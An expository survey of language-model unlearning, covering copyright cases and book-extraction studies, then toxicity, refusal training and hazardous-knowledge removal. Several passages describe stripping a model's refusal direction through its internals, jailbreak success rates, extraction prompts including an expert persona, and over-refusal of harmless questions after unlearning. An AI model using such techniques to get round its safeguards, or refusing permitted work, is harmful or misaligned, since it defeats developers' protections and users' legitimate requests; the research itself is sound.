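A newspaper can object when a model reproduces its article about a company's new chief executive, but it has no copyright in the fact that she got the job. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone can use the facts and ideas. A copyright request therefore differs from a privacy request, which is often about the fact itself.

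Under US law (17 U.S.C. 102(b)), copyright never covers an idea, procedure, concept, principle or discovery, however a work describes it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied more than a thousand listings from a rival telephone company's customer directory. The Supreme Court found no infringement, because names, towns and phone numbers are facts and an alphabetical list of them isn't original. Copyright therefore doesn't prevent anyone from copying a phone number, even one that a privacy request would cover. Most other countries draw a similar line between expression and ideas.

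For the newspaper article, the developer's target is the passage and anything close to it. Changing a few words is not enough. As Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a derivative work doesn't have to contain the whole original, only a substantial amount of its protectable expression. If $x$ is the passage and $N(x)$ contains every text similar enough to count as a copy of it, the model should satisfy

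$$\Pr[\text{output}\in N(x)\mid\text{prompt}]\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(q)\approx g_{\text{before}}(q)$$

The first condition applies to every prompt that doesn't already supply the text, and $\tau$ is a small probability. In the second, $q$ is any question about the facts in the article, and $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers. Here $g(q)$ should stay where it was, whereas a developer erasing a fact wants it to fall to the level of guessing. $N(x)$ is hard to define because courts decide case by case what is too similar.

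### Facts about invented worlds

Fiction makes it harder to separate protected wording from unprotected facts. It is an ordinary fact that J. K. Rowling wrote the Harry Potter books, but she made up Hogwarts and everything that happens there. In 1998, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the publisher of *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy. The publisher argued that it had only used facts about the show, but the court held that those facts were protected expression because the scriptwriters had invented them. Ten years later, another New York court blocked an unauthorised Harry Potter encyclopaedia, largely because it took more of Rowling's work than a reference guide needed.

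A language model can learn details of a story the same way it learns other facts. It can learn (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts) from many texts and supply the answer in many wordings, as it does with (France, capital, Paris). One answer about Harry's school would hardly infringe copyright, but a book-length guide to the wizarding world might. Whether a plot detail may stay in a model therefore depends partly on how much of the plot the model puts into one output, and unlearning the detail doesn't control that.

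### How much of a book a model holds

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ is the stretch of 100 tokens. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. They counted the 50 tokens as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model reaches it only by giving the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 87%. On books published after the models were trained, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

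Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues could extract passages covering about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from this model, and 43% of the novel lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. They could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Llama's developer, Meta. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection the books came from, so an average does not show how much memorisation varies between books.

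They also tried to recover the whole Harry Potter novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, with a short program that inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

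A forget set containing only the publisher's copy may be too small, because a model can learn passages from quotations elsewhere. The study also found that models from several companies had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Phi 4 could continue famous quotations from one copyrighted book, even though its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

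### Whether the weights are a copy

If a model can regenerate a novel, its weights may legally count as a copy. Two European courts ruled differently on this question, a week apart, in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with short prompts such as "What are the lyrics of" and the song's title, and received altered versions. For some requests, they used custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off and an instruction to act as an expert who could reproduce lyrics correctly.

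The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. It held that memorisation is a reproduction under German copyright law, even if no one can identify a separate block of data that holds the song. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because such simple prompts had not provoked the infringement. The order separately forbids copies of the lyrics in the models and copies, including altered ones, in the chatbot's answers.

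The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The EU's Court of Justice may also address some of the same questions of interpretation in C-250/25, a Hungarian case already before it that the Munich judges mentioned, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

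The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained on photographs from Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any of the copying took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The High Court rejected the remaining claim, that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that on the evidence the weights had never contained or stored any infringing copies.

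Getty had not claimed that they did. The trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. A key question on appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy of it, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Neither appeal has yet produced a published ruling that settles the matter.

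The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the models had reproduced particular lyrics, while the parties in the London case did not dispute whether the photographs were in the weights. An English court might decide differently about a language model that can reproduce a whole novel. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that US courts had so far not been receptive to the argument that models are derivative works of their training data, but they think their results support that argument for some models and some books.

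The Munich ruling matters for unlearning because it separately prohibits keeping copies of song lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers. A filter could block the lyrics in answers, but the copies would remain in the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, yet still put the obligation on the provider. If the higher courts agree, suppressing memorised wording will not be enough, even if no user ever sees it.

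### The Harry Potter project

The best-known attempt to remove a copyrighted work from a language model was aimed mostly at something other than the wording. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama2-7B to behave like a model that had never trained on the novels. They rejected gradient ascent. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", gradient ascent penalises the model for understanding "my name is". And if it makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model just switches to "Hermione". They decided to give the model something else to predict, in four steps:

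1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favours Harry Potter completions even more strongly. They call this copy the reinforced model.
2. Have GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each. The list had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch.
3. Run the original model on the books with the substitutes in place, and record its score for every possible next token. Then lower the score of each token that the reinforced model rates more highly.
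4. Train the original model to predict the token with the best remaining score, but show it the real text of the books.

The calculation in the third step is

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{sub}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{sub}})$$

where $v_{\text{sub}}$ contains the original model's scores on the text with substitutes, $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ contains the reinforced model's scores on the real text, and $\alpha$ was 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence breaks off after "on his way to find", and that $v_{\text{sub}}$ is 5 for "Ron" and 4 for "her". The reinforced model gives "Ron" 9 and "her" 3. The score for "Ron" drops to $5-5\times4=-15$, while "her" keeps its 4 and becomes the token the model learns to predict.

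After this training, when given text about Harry and Hogwarts, the model continues it as if the story were about somebody else. Eldan and Russinovich describe their goal as forgetting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", which is closer to a fact triple than to a passage. Their forget set also suggests that they targeted facts, since it included a million tokens of artificial discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about the novels, in addition to 2.1 million tokens from the novels themselves. They expected that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books, and regarded this as a side effect that further training could repair. A model retrained without the novels would still have learned what was in the article.

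The tests in "Who's Harry Potter?" also measured knowledge. On 300 prompts that invited the model to reveal what it knew about the books, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. The main training took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and scores on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. The tests did not measure whether the model could still continue a page of a novel word for word.

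Some knowledge also survived. When Eldan and Russinovich asked the model for famous fictional schools, it named Hogwarts but placed the school in a series called "Harry Hex". They published the model and invited others to look for more surviving knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model explained who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another test, concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported.

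### Textbooks and excerpts as forget sets

A later paper, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, also presents its Harry Potter experiment as a test of removing copyrighted content, but measures success with a four-option quiz about the stories. The researchers compared excerpts from the novels with an artificial textbook. GPT-4o-mini planned the textbook by dividing the subject into ten areas and listing points to cover in each for readers from primary school to PhD level. It then wrote 4,000 chapters, from which the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. They also tried a simple textbook, which the model wrote without this planning.

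The table shows accuracy on the quiz, where guessing gives 25%. ELM (erasure of language memory) and RR (representation rerouting) are two other unlearning methods.

| Model and method | Before | Excerpts | Full textbook | Simple textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 71.7% | 53.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama3-8B, RMU | 75.6% | 36.8% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama3-8B, RR | 75.6% | 31.6% | 25.5% | 42.5% |

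The full textbook removed more knowledge than the excerpts in all three cases. With RMU, it also did far less damage. Llama3-8B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.3% to 20.6% after training against the excerpts, but only to 73.3% after training against the textbook. In one of the study's three other combinations of model and method, the quiz scores were almost equal. In the other two, the published results for excerpts and textbook are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

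The simple textbook did worse than the full one each time, and with RR it did worse than the excerpts, so textbook style alone is not enough. The variety of the full version probably helps, because it states each fact in more ways.

None of this shows that training against a textbook would stop a model from reciting the novels. The textbook describes the story without using Rowling's sentences, and the quiz doesn't test recitation. A publisher who objects to copying needs a forget set made of the actual passages, including copies and near-copies on other websites. Training against a textbook could also make the model forget facts the publisher has no right to control, such as who wrote the books and when. A textbook suits a developer who wants the model to forget the whole fictional world.

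### Losing the passage or losing the plot

Unlearning does most of what copyright requires if the model can no longer reproduce a novel's wording but can still summarise its plot, though very detailed summaries might still infringe. For a news article, removing the wording and keeping the facts would be a complete success. Unlearning would fail if the model could no longer name Harry Potter's friends but could still continue a page of the book from its opening, because the model could still infringe even though a quiz on the book's facts would suggest that it had forgotten the book.

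Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, measured both kinds of loss on the Harry Potter books. They used a four-option and a two-option quiz, and a passage score that adds up the probabilities a model gives to each correct next token:

$$\text{DRMA}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M}\left(p_{d,1}+p_{d,2}+\dots+p_{d,n-1}\right)$$

Here $p_{d,t}$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$ of document $d$, given the true text before it. The average runs over $M$ documents of $n$ tokens each. The score is roughly the number of tokens per document that the model would predict correctly if given the true text before each one.

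| Method | Four-option quiz | Two-option quiz | Passage score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 62.1% | 2,560 | 46.4% |
| Harry Potter project | 33.9% | 56.3% | 2,161 | 43.1% |
| ELM | 33.9% | 62.2% | 1,394 | 45.8% |
| NPO | 30.7% | 60.2% | 2,287 | 44.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.4% | 49.9% | about 0 | 26.9% |
| OBLIVIATE | 25.8% | 49.6% | 7 | 45.6% |

ELM came closest to removing the passage while keeping the plot. It cut the passage score by 46%, while the score on the two-option quiz didn't change and the score on the four-option quiz fell a little. NPO cut the passage score by only 11%, but the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on the four-option quiz. Eldan and Russinovich's method is the best-known way of removing a copyrighted book, but its effect was modest, lowering the passage score by 16%. These are differences of degree,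 and the original model knew so little about the plot that the quizzes could detect little forgetting.

The passage score overstates memorisation, because a model that had never seen the novels would still predict many of their words, such as "said" and "the". Suppose such a model would score 2,000 (an invented figure). Memorisation would then account for only 560 of the original 2,560, and the Harry Potter project would have removed 71% of that memorisation, not 16%. ELM's score would be well below that of a model without the books. OBLIVIATE's score of 7 would suggest damage to the model's ordinary language on these texts, since it could hardly predict any of their words. Xu and colleagues treat lower scores as better and give no figure for a model without the books.

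Cooper and colleagues' measure largely avoids this problem, because a model hardly ever has even a 0.1% chance of producing a 50-token passage it hasn't memorised. Using it on an unlearned model alongside a plot quiz would separate the two outcomes more clearly, much as the MUSE benchmark scores recited text and knowledge separately. The original model would need to be able to recite a good part of the book. Merullo and colleagues' edit removed most recitation and kept 74–86% of closed-book accuracy, which suggests that a model can lose much of the wording and keep most of the facts, though they didn't test it on a novel and its plot.

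## Harmful behaviour and hazardous knowledge

A publisher can give a developer the pages that a model should stop reciting, but a company whose chatbot insults customers has no equivalent text to provide. Although it can collect past insults, the next one will probably use different words. The problem is a behaviour that occurs too often, and no statement held in the model corresponds to it.

### What a model knows and what it tends to do

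A model still holds a fact if any prompt draws out the answer more reliably than guessing would. A tendency is a rate over many prompts. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the distribution of prompts that users send, and let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The tendency of a model with weights $\theta$ is then

$$T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

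If even one prompt recovers a private phone number, the attempt to remove it has failed. A single rude reply from a chatbot is much weaker evidence that an attempt to remove rudeness failed, because the company running the chatbot may be content if the rate of such replies falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. That rate also depends on the users, since the same model can give rude replies rarely to polite customers and often to people who try to provoke it.

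Toxicity, bias and willingness to help with harm are all tendencies in this sense. Willingness is the easiest to confuse with knowledge. Suppose two models know equally well which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. One explains to an angry user how to use the gas against a neighbour, and the other declines. A third model might be as willing as the first but get the chemistry wrong. If a developer made the first model forget the chemistry, it could no longer help the angry user, but it also couldn't warn someone who was about to mix the products to clean a bathroom.

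### Why nobody can list a behaviour

A list of insults could never be complete, and whether a sentence belongs on it depends on context as well as wording. "You people never learn" is abuse when a chatbot writes it to a customer, but it could also be a line in a play or evidence in a report on harassment.

Bias may lie in the proportions of a model's outputs rather than in any single output. Suppose a model writes "she" in 95 of 100 stories about nurses. None of the 95 stories is objectionable by itself, and a developer who used them as a forget set would be penalising the model for writing about women who are nurses. If gradient ascent continued for long enough, the model might write "he" in nearly all its stories about nurses instead.

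### How a model represents toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxicity inside GPT2-medium, a small model with 24 layers. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden representations, on 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. It correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. The probe is a vector, and the further a representation points along it, the more likely the text is to be toxic.

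They then searched the MLP layers for weights that push representations in that direction. The output of an MLP layer is a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed value vector, and each $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a fixed key that determines how much of $\mathbf{v}_i$ the layer adds for the input $\mathbf{x}$. The function $\sigma$ keeps $m_i$ close to zero unless the key and the input point in similar directions. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. When they converted these into words, one vector in layer 18 gave "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". The examples they list all come from the second half of the model. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model was writing lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke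 abuse.

Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The score fell to 0.208, but the weights had hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Small changes across many layers had shifted the hidden representations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten, and the score went back up to 0.458.

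Part of the explanation turned out to be wrong. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, took four models from before DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, which left a modest net reduction.

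The experiment with seven keys is compatible with this, because amplifying a few toxic vectors can make a model abusive even if suppressing them contributed only a little to making it polite. Yang and colleagues also confirm that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged. But if toxicity depends so little on any small group of neurons, a developer can't expect to remove it by deleting one such group.

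### What refusal training changes

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in a later stage called post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this stage. To locate facts, they used a version of causal tracing with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one hidden representation at a time from the true statement to the false one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". This showed which layers and positions affect the answer.

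For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The overall pattern was therefore stable, although single positions could differ by as much as half the scale. Representations copied from the original model usually worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the opposite direction often failed, which suggests that post-training also added something new.

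Refusal was much less stable. Du and colleagues took a model's average representation of 128 harmful requests and subtracted its average representation of 128 harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, they could remove it from any representation $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

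The fully post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the direction found in the original model reduced it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the original model's direction made it refuse 8%. The contrast was weaker in a partly post-trained version, which refused 85% of harmless requests with the original model's direction added.

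These percentages count replies that begin with phrases such as "I can't", so they don't show whether the other replies contained useful instructions. Refusal is also only one behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether toxicity or bias changes in the same way. It does show that a developer can add a strong tendency to refuse while leaving the model's factual knowledge roughly unchanged, and that someone with access to the model's internals can remove that tendency.

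### Different objectives for knowledge and toxicity

Atil and colleagues cite both Lee's and Du's studies as reasons to treat the removal of hazardous knowledge and of toxicity as separate problems. Their method for hazardous knowledge follows the plan of RMU, which pushes representations of forget-set text towards a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and holds those of other text in place. They replace its squared distances with angles. Let $\mathbf{h}_t$ be the representation of token $t$ in the model under training, and $\mathbf{h}^{0}_t$ its representation in the frozen original. The losses for one token are then

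$$\ell_F(t)=1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\,c\,\mathbf{u})\qquad\qquad \ell_R(t)=1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\,\mathbf{h}^{0}_t)$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the sum of $\ell_F$ over the tokens of each text in the forget set, averaged over the texts. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the same average for $\ell_R$ on the retain set. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}/(\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert)$, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the stretching factor $c$ cancels out. For example, if $\mathbf{u}$ is $(1,0)$, the representations $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ both have a cosine of 0.6 with $\mathbf{u}$ and a loss of 0.4. With $c=10$, RMU's squared distances for them would be 65 and 2,000. Atil and colleagues argue that the important information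 is in a representation's direction, so a harmless change in length shouldn't affect the loss.

They also had the program learn $\alpha$, the weight on the retain loss, by reinforcement learning, because the best value varied greatly between models. The program is rewarded for lowering the total loss, $\mathcal{L}_F+\alpha\mathcal{L}_R$. This reward is questionable because a smaller $\alpha$ lowers the total directly, even if the model retains less.

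When they reused the knowledge objective on toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They therefore trained probes at several layers of each model, as Lee and colleagues had done at the last layer of GPT2-medium. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes from most pairs of layers had a cosine below 0.5, so no single direction stood for toxicity throughout the model. The loss they designed for toxicity uses a separate probe direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each layer $i$ in a chosen set $I$. For one toxic text, it is

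$$\ell_{\text{toxic}}=\sum_{i\in I}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_i)^2$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the representation of the text's last token in layer $i$. Training lowers the average of this sum over all the toxic texts. If the probe's direction in some layer is $(1,0)$ and the representation is $(3,4)$, that layer contributes $3^2=9$. Training can bring this to zero by moving the representation to $(0,4)$, which removes the part the probe reads and leaves the rest. Atil and colleagues applied the loss to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and toxicity fell by 6–24%.

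That is a clear improvement, but its cause is uncertain. The toxicity objective differs from the knowledge objective in its direction, the tokens it uses and the number of layers it acts on. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, applying the toxicity loss to one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while applying it to three or more reduced toxicity further on average. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the number of layers. Atil and colleagues don't report testing the knowledge objective on nine layers or the toxicity objective on hazardous knowledge.

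The toxicity loss might also make the model worse at recognising abuse, because it removes the signal that the probes use to recognise toxic text. The experiments didn't test for this side effect.

To judge forgetting and general ability together, they multiply two numbers:

$$S=\bar{U}\cdot\bar{R},\qquad \bar{R}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{R-0.25}{0.75}\right)$$

$R$ is the model's accuracy on a four-choice test of general knowledge, so $\bar{R}$ is zero for a model that only guesses. For toxicity, $\bar{U}$ is one minus the toxicity score. For hazardous knowledge, $\bar{U}$ rises as the model's accuracy on questions testing that knowledge falls. Higher values of both $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{U}$ are better.

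| Model | Knowledge: original | RMU | Cosine objective | Toxicity: original | RMU | Multi-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The multi-layer objective gave the best toxicity score on every model, but on three of the four it improved on the untreated model by only 0.02 or 0.03. The cosine objective's score of 0.00 on Llama is a serious failure, because the model's general knowledge must have dropped to about the level of guessing. The forgetting factor could be zero only if the model answered every dangerous question correctly. RMU left the knowledge scores of Llama and Qwen unchanged, so it may have been a weak baseline. The study supports designing objectives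 for their targets, but because it tested only four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it is limited evidence for these two objectives in particular.

### When unlearning one harm weakens others

If harmful behaviour can't be listed, an unlearning method has to generalise from examples. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning sometimes generalises surprisingly far. They trained models to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, then tested them on 100 others. They call the result a ripple effect. For example, a model that unlearned the steps for theft might also stop giving the steps for making a bomb.

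The table shows how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) drew harmful answers to the 100 new requests, and how often each model refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Safe Unlearning combines NPO with training on refusals and ordinary conversations. Circuit breaking changes the model's representations of harmful answers so that they are at right angles to the original ones.

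| Method | Mistral-7B: jailbreaks succeed | Mistral-7B: harmless questions refused | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.2% | 2.8% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Training on refusals only | 27.3% | 5.6% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DPO, strong setting | 0.4% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 7.4% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
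| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 29.6% |

Training on refusals alone was far less effective than any method that made the harmful answers less likely. A jailbreak changes the request a great deal but barely changes the answer, so a model that has learned to avoid the answer is harder to jailbreak. These methods also caused more unnecessary refusals, especially on Llama, where Safe Unlearning refused almost 30% of the harmless questions.

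Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect spreads because harmful answers are similar. Their hidden representations cluster together, and many contain the same steps, such as getting a false identity document. The models also unlearned some ordinary phrases in harmful contexts. In one example, the probability of opening a harmful answer with "Here are some ways" fell from 23% to almost zero.

The models probably still had the knowledge. They gave useful answers to 97–99% of harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1's perplexity on harmful answers to the new requests was 589,000. If it had spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, its perplexity would have been about 128,000. To do worse than even guessing, a model generally has to recognise a text and avoid it. A few extreme answers could have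 inflated the average, but the result is consistent with Ren and colleagues' view that such methods suppress whatever resembles the forget set.

The avoidance goes beyond the opening words. When Zhang and colleagues forced the models to begin with a phrase such as "Here's how to make a bomb:", Safe Unlearning still prevented every harmful answer to the new requests.

The ripple effect was weaker for bias and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues tested the unlearned Llama on 240 questions from 16 risk categories, using an automated search for text that would break its defences. Many of the failures involved discrimination or hate speech, where a request to sort people's profiles by nationality, for example, could produce a biased answer. They explain that such harms aren't tied to explicit knowledge, so the model has no steps or ingredients to unlearn. Requests whose harm depends on their purpose,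 such as how to build a chemical sprayer, were also difficult. The rates for individual categories are rough because each had 15 questions, but the pattern is what one would expect if unlearning works best on content that different harmful answers share.

### Specifying only what to keep

Another way to avoid listing harms is to list what the model should still be able to do. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, train a model to keep one field, such as medicine, and to forget everything else. Their forget set is text that the model generates itself, about 40,000 samples in all:

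$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\log p_\theta(x)=D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta,\,p_u)-T\log V$$

$p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over texts of $T$ tokens, $V$ is the size of its vocabulary and $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every text the probability $V^{-T}$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It can't be negative, so the loss has a floor at $-T\log V$, which the model reaches when it finds every next token equally likely. Gradient ascent on a fixed forget set has no such floor. The full loss balances forgetting against ordinary training on the field to be kept:

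$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

When the trained model's predictions for a prompt are close to uniform, a program replaces the model's output with a fixed, polite refusal so that the user doesn't see gibberish.

Exclusive Unlearning lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to zero. DPO lowered it to 6.7%, and gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples lowered it to 21.0%. The gap was wider on OLMo-2-7B, where jailbreaks succeeded 0.3% of the time after Exclusive Unlearning, 28.6% after DPO and 42.1% after gradient ascent. Exclusive Unlearning also lowered the average score on four medical quizzes, from 36.7% to 36.1% for the Llama model and from 50.6% to 47.5% for OLMo. Sasaki and colleagues' explanation is that a jailbreak can move a harmful request out of the region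 of the model's hidden representations that ordinary unlearning targets, but this doesn't help the attacker if the model has forgotten everything outside medicine.

Keeping only medicine reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.3% to 0.4%. Sasaki and colleagues accept that the method doesn't suit general assistants. They also found that further training on 400 ordinary examples brought the success rate of attacks back to about 40%, and conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities more than it erases them.

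Some dangers may also lie within the field a developer wants to keep. A medical model needs to know about lethal doses and infectious diseases, and it may have trouble distinguishing a question about misusing this knowledge from one about treating a patient. The method would be weakest in these cases.

### Which side hazardous knowledge belongs on

Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous microbe consists of facts and procedures, like other knowledge in a model. Researchers often discuss it together with insults and bias because people single it out by what someone might do with it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "harmful knowledge" for anything a harmful answer requires, whether that is the steps for making a bomb or a racist joke. Atil and colleagues classify hazardous information as knowledge. Their classification is more useful because the developer has to stop every prompt from drawing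 the information out, and reducing how often the model reveals it on average isn't enough.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, set an even stricter requirement. They distinguish three results: the model stops giving the information, its internal representations of it weaken, or it truly forgets, meaning it matches a model retrained without the forget set. They consider the first enough for copyrighted text in ordinary conditions but require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. No method they reviewed reliably achieves it. The requirement is most convincing when anyone can download the weights and retrain the model. A company that keeps its weights private can also monitor what users ask, although Shankar and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get past suppression with prompts alone.

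Removing hazardous knowledge completely would still leave some of the danger. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material on biological threats, which comes close to the ideal of a model retrained without the hazardous data. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

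Yet the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, for instance from a search tool. They lacked the knowledge, but filtering had not made them less likely to apply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. To deal with hazardous knowledge, a developer may therefore need to change both what the model knows and how it tends to behave.

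The boundary is also uncertain. The 8.42% came from a simple rule that rejected any document containing at least two terms from a list, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Much of what the filter caught must have been ordinary biology. Deciding how much of it is worth losing requires a judgement about risk that can't be made from the facts alone.

### Refusal training and filtering as alternatives

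For toxicity and bias, developers may do better with preference training than with unlearning, because preference training shows the model what to do instead. A company wants its chatbot to answer an irritated customer politely, not just to avoid insulting them. The reported reductions in toxicity are also larger for preference training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the preference-training method DPO cut toxicity scores by about 50–62%, compared with 6–24% for Atil and colleagues' unlearning method. Both groups used the same collection of provocative prompts but scored the replies with different classifiers, so the comparison is only approximate.

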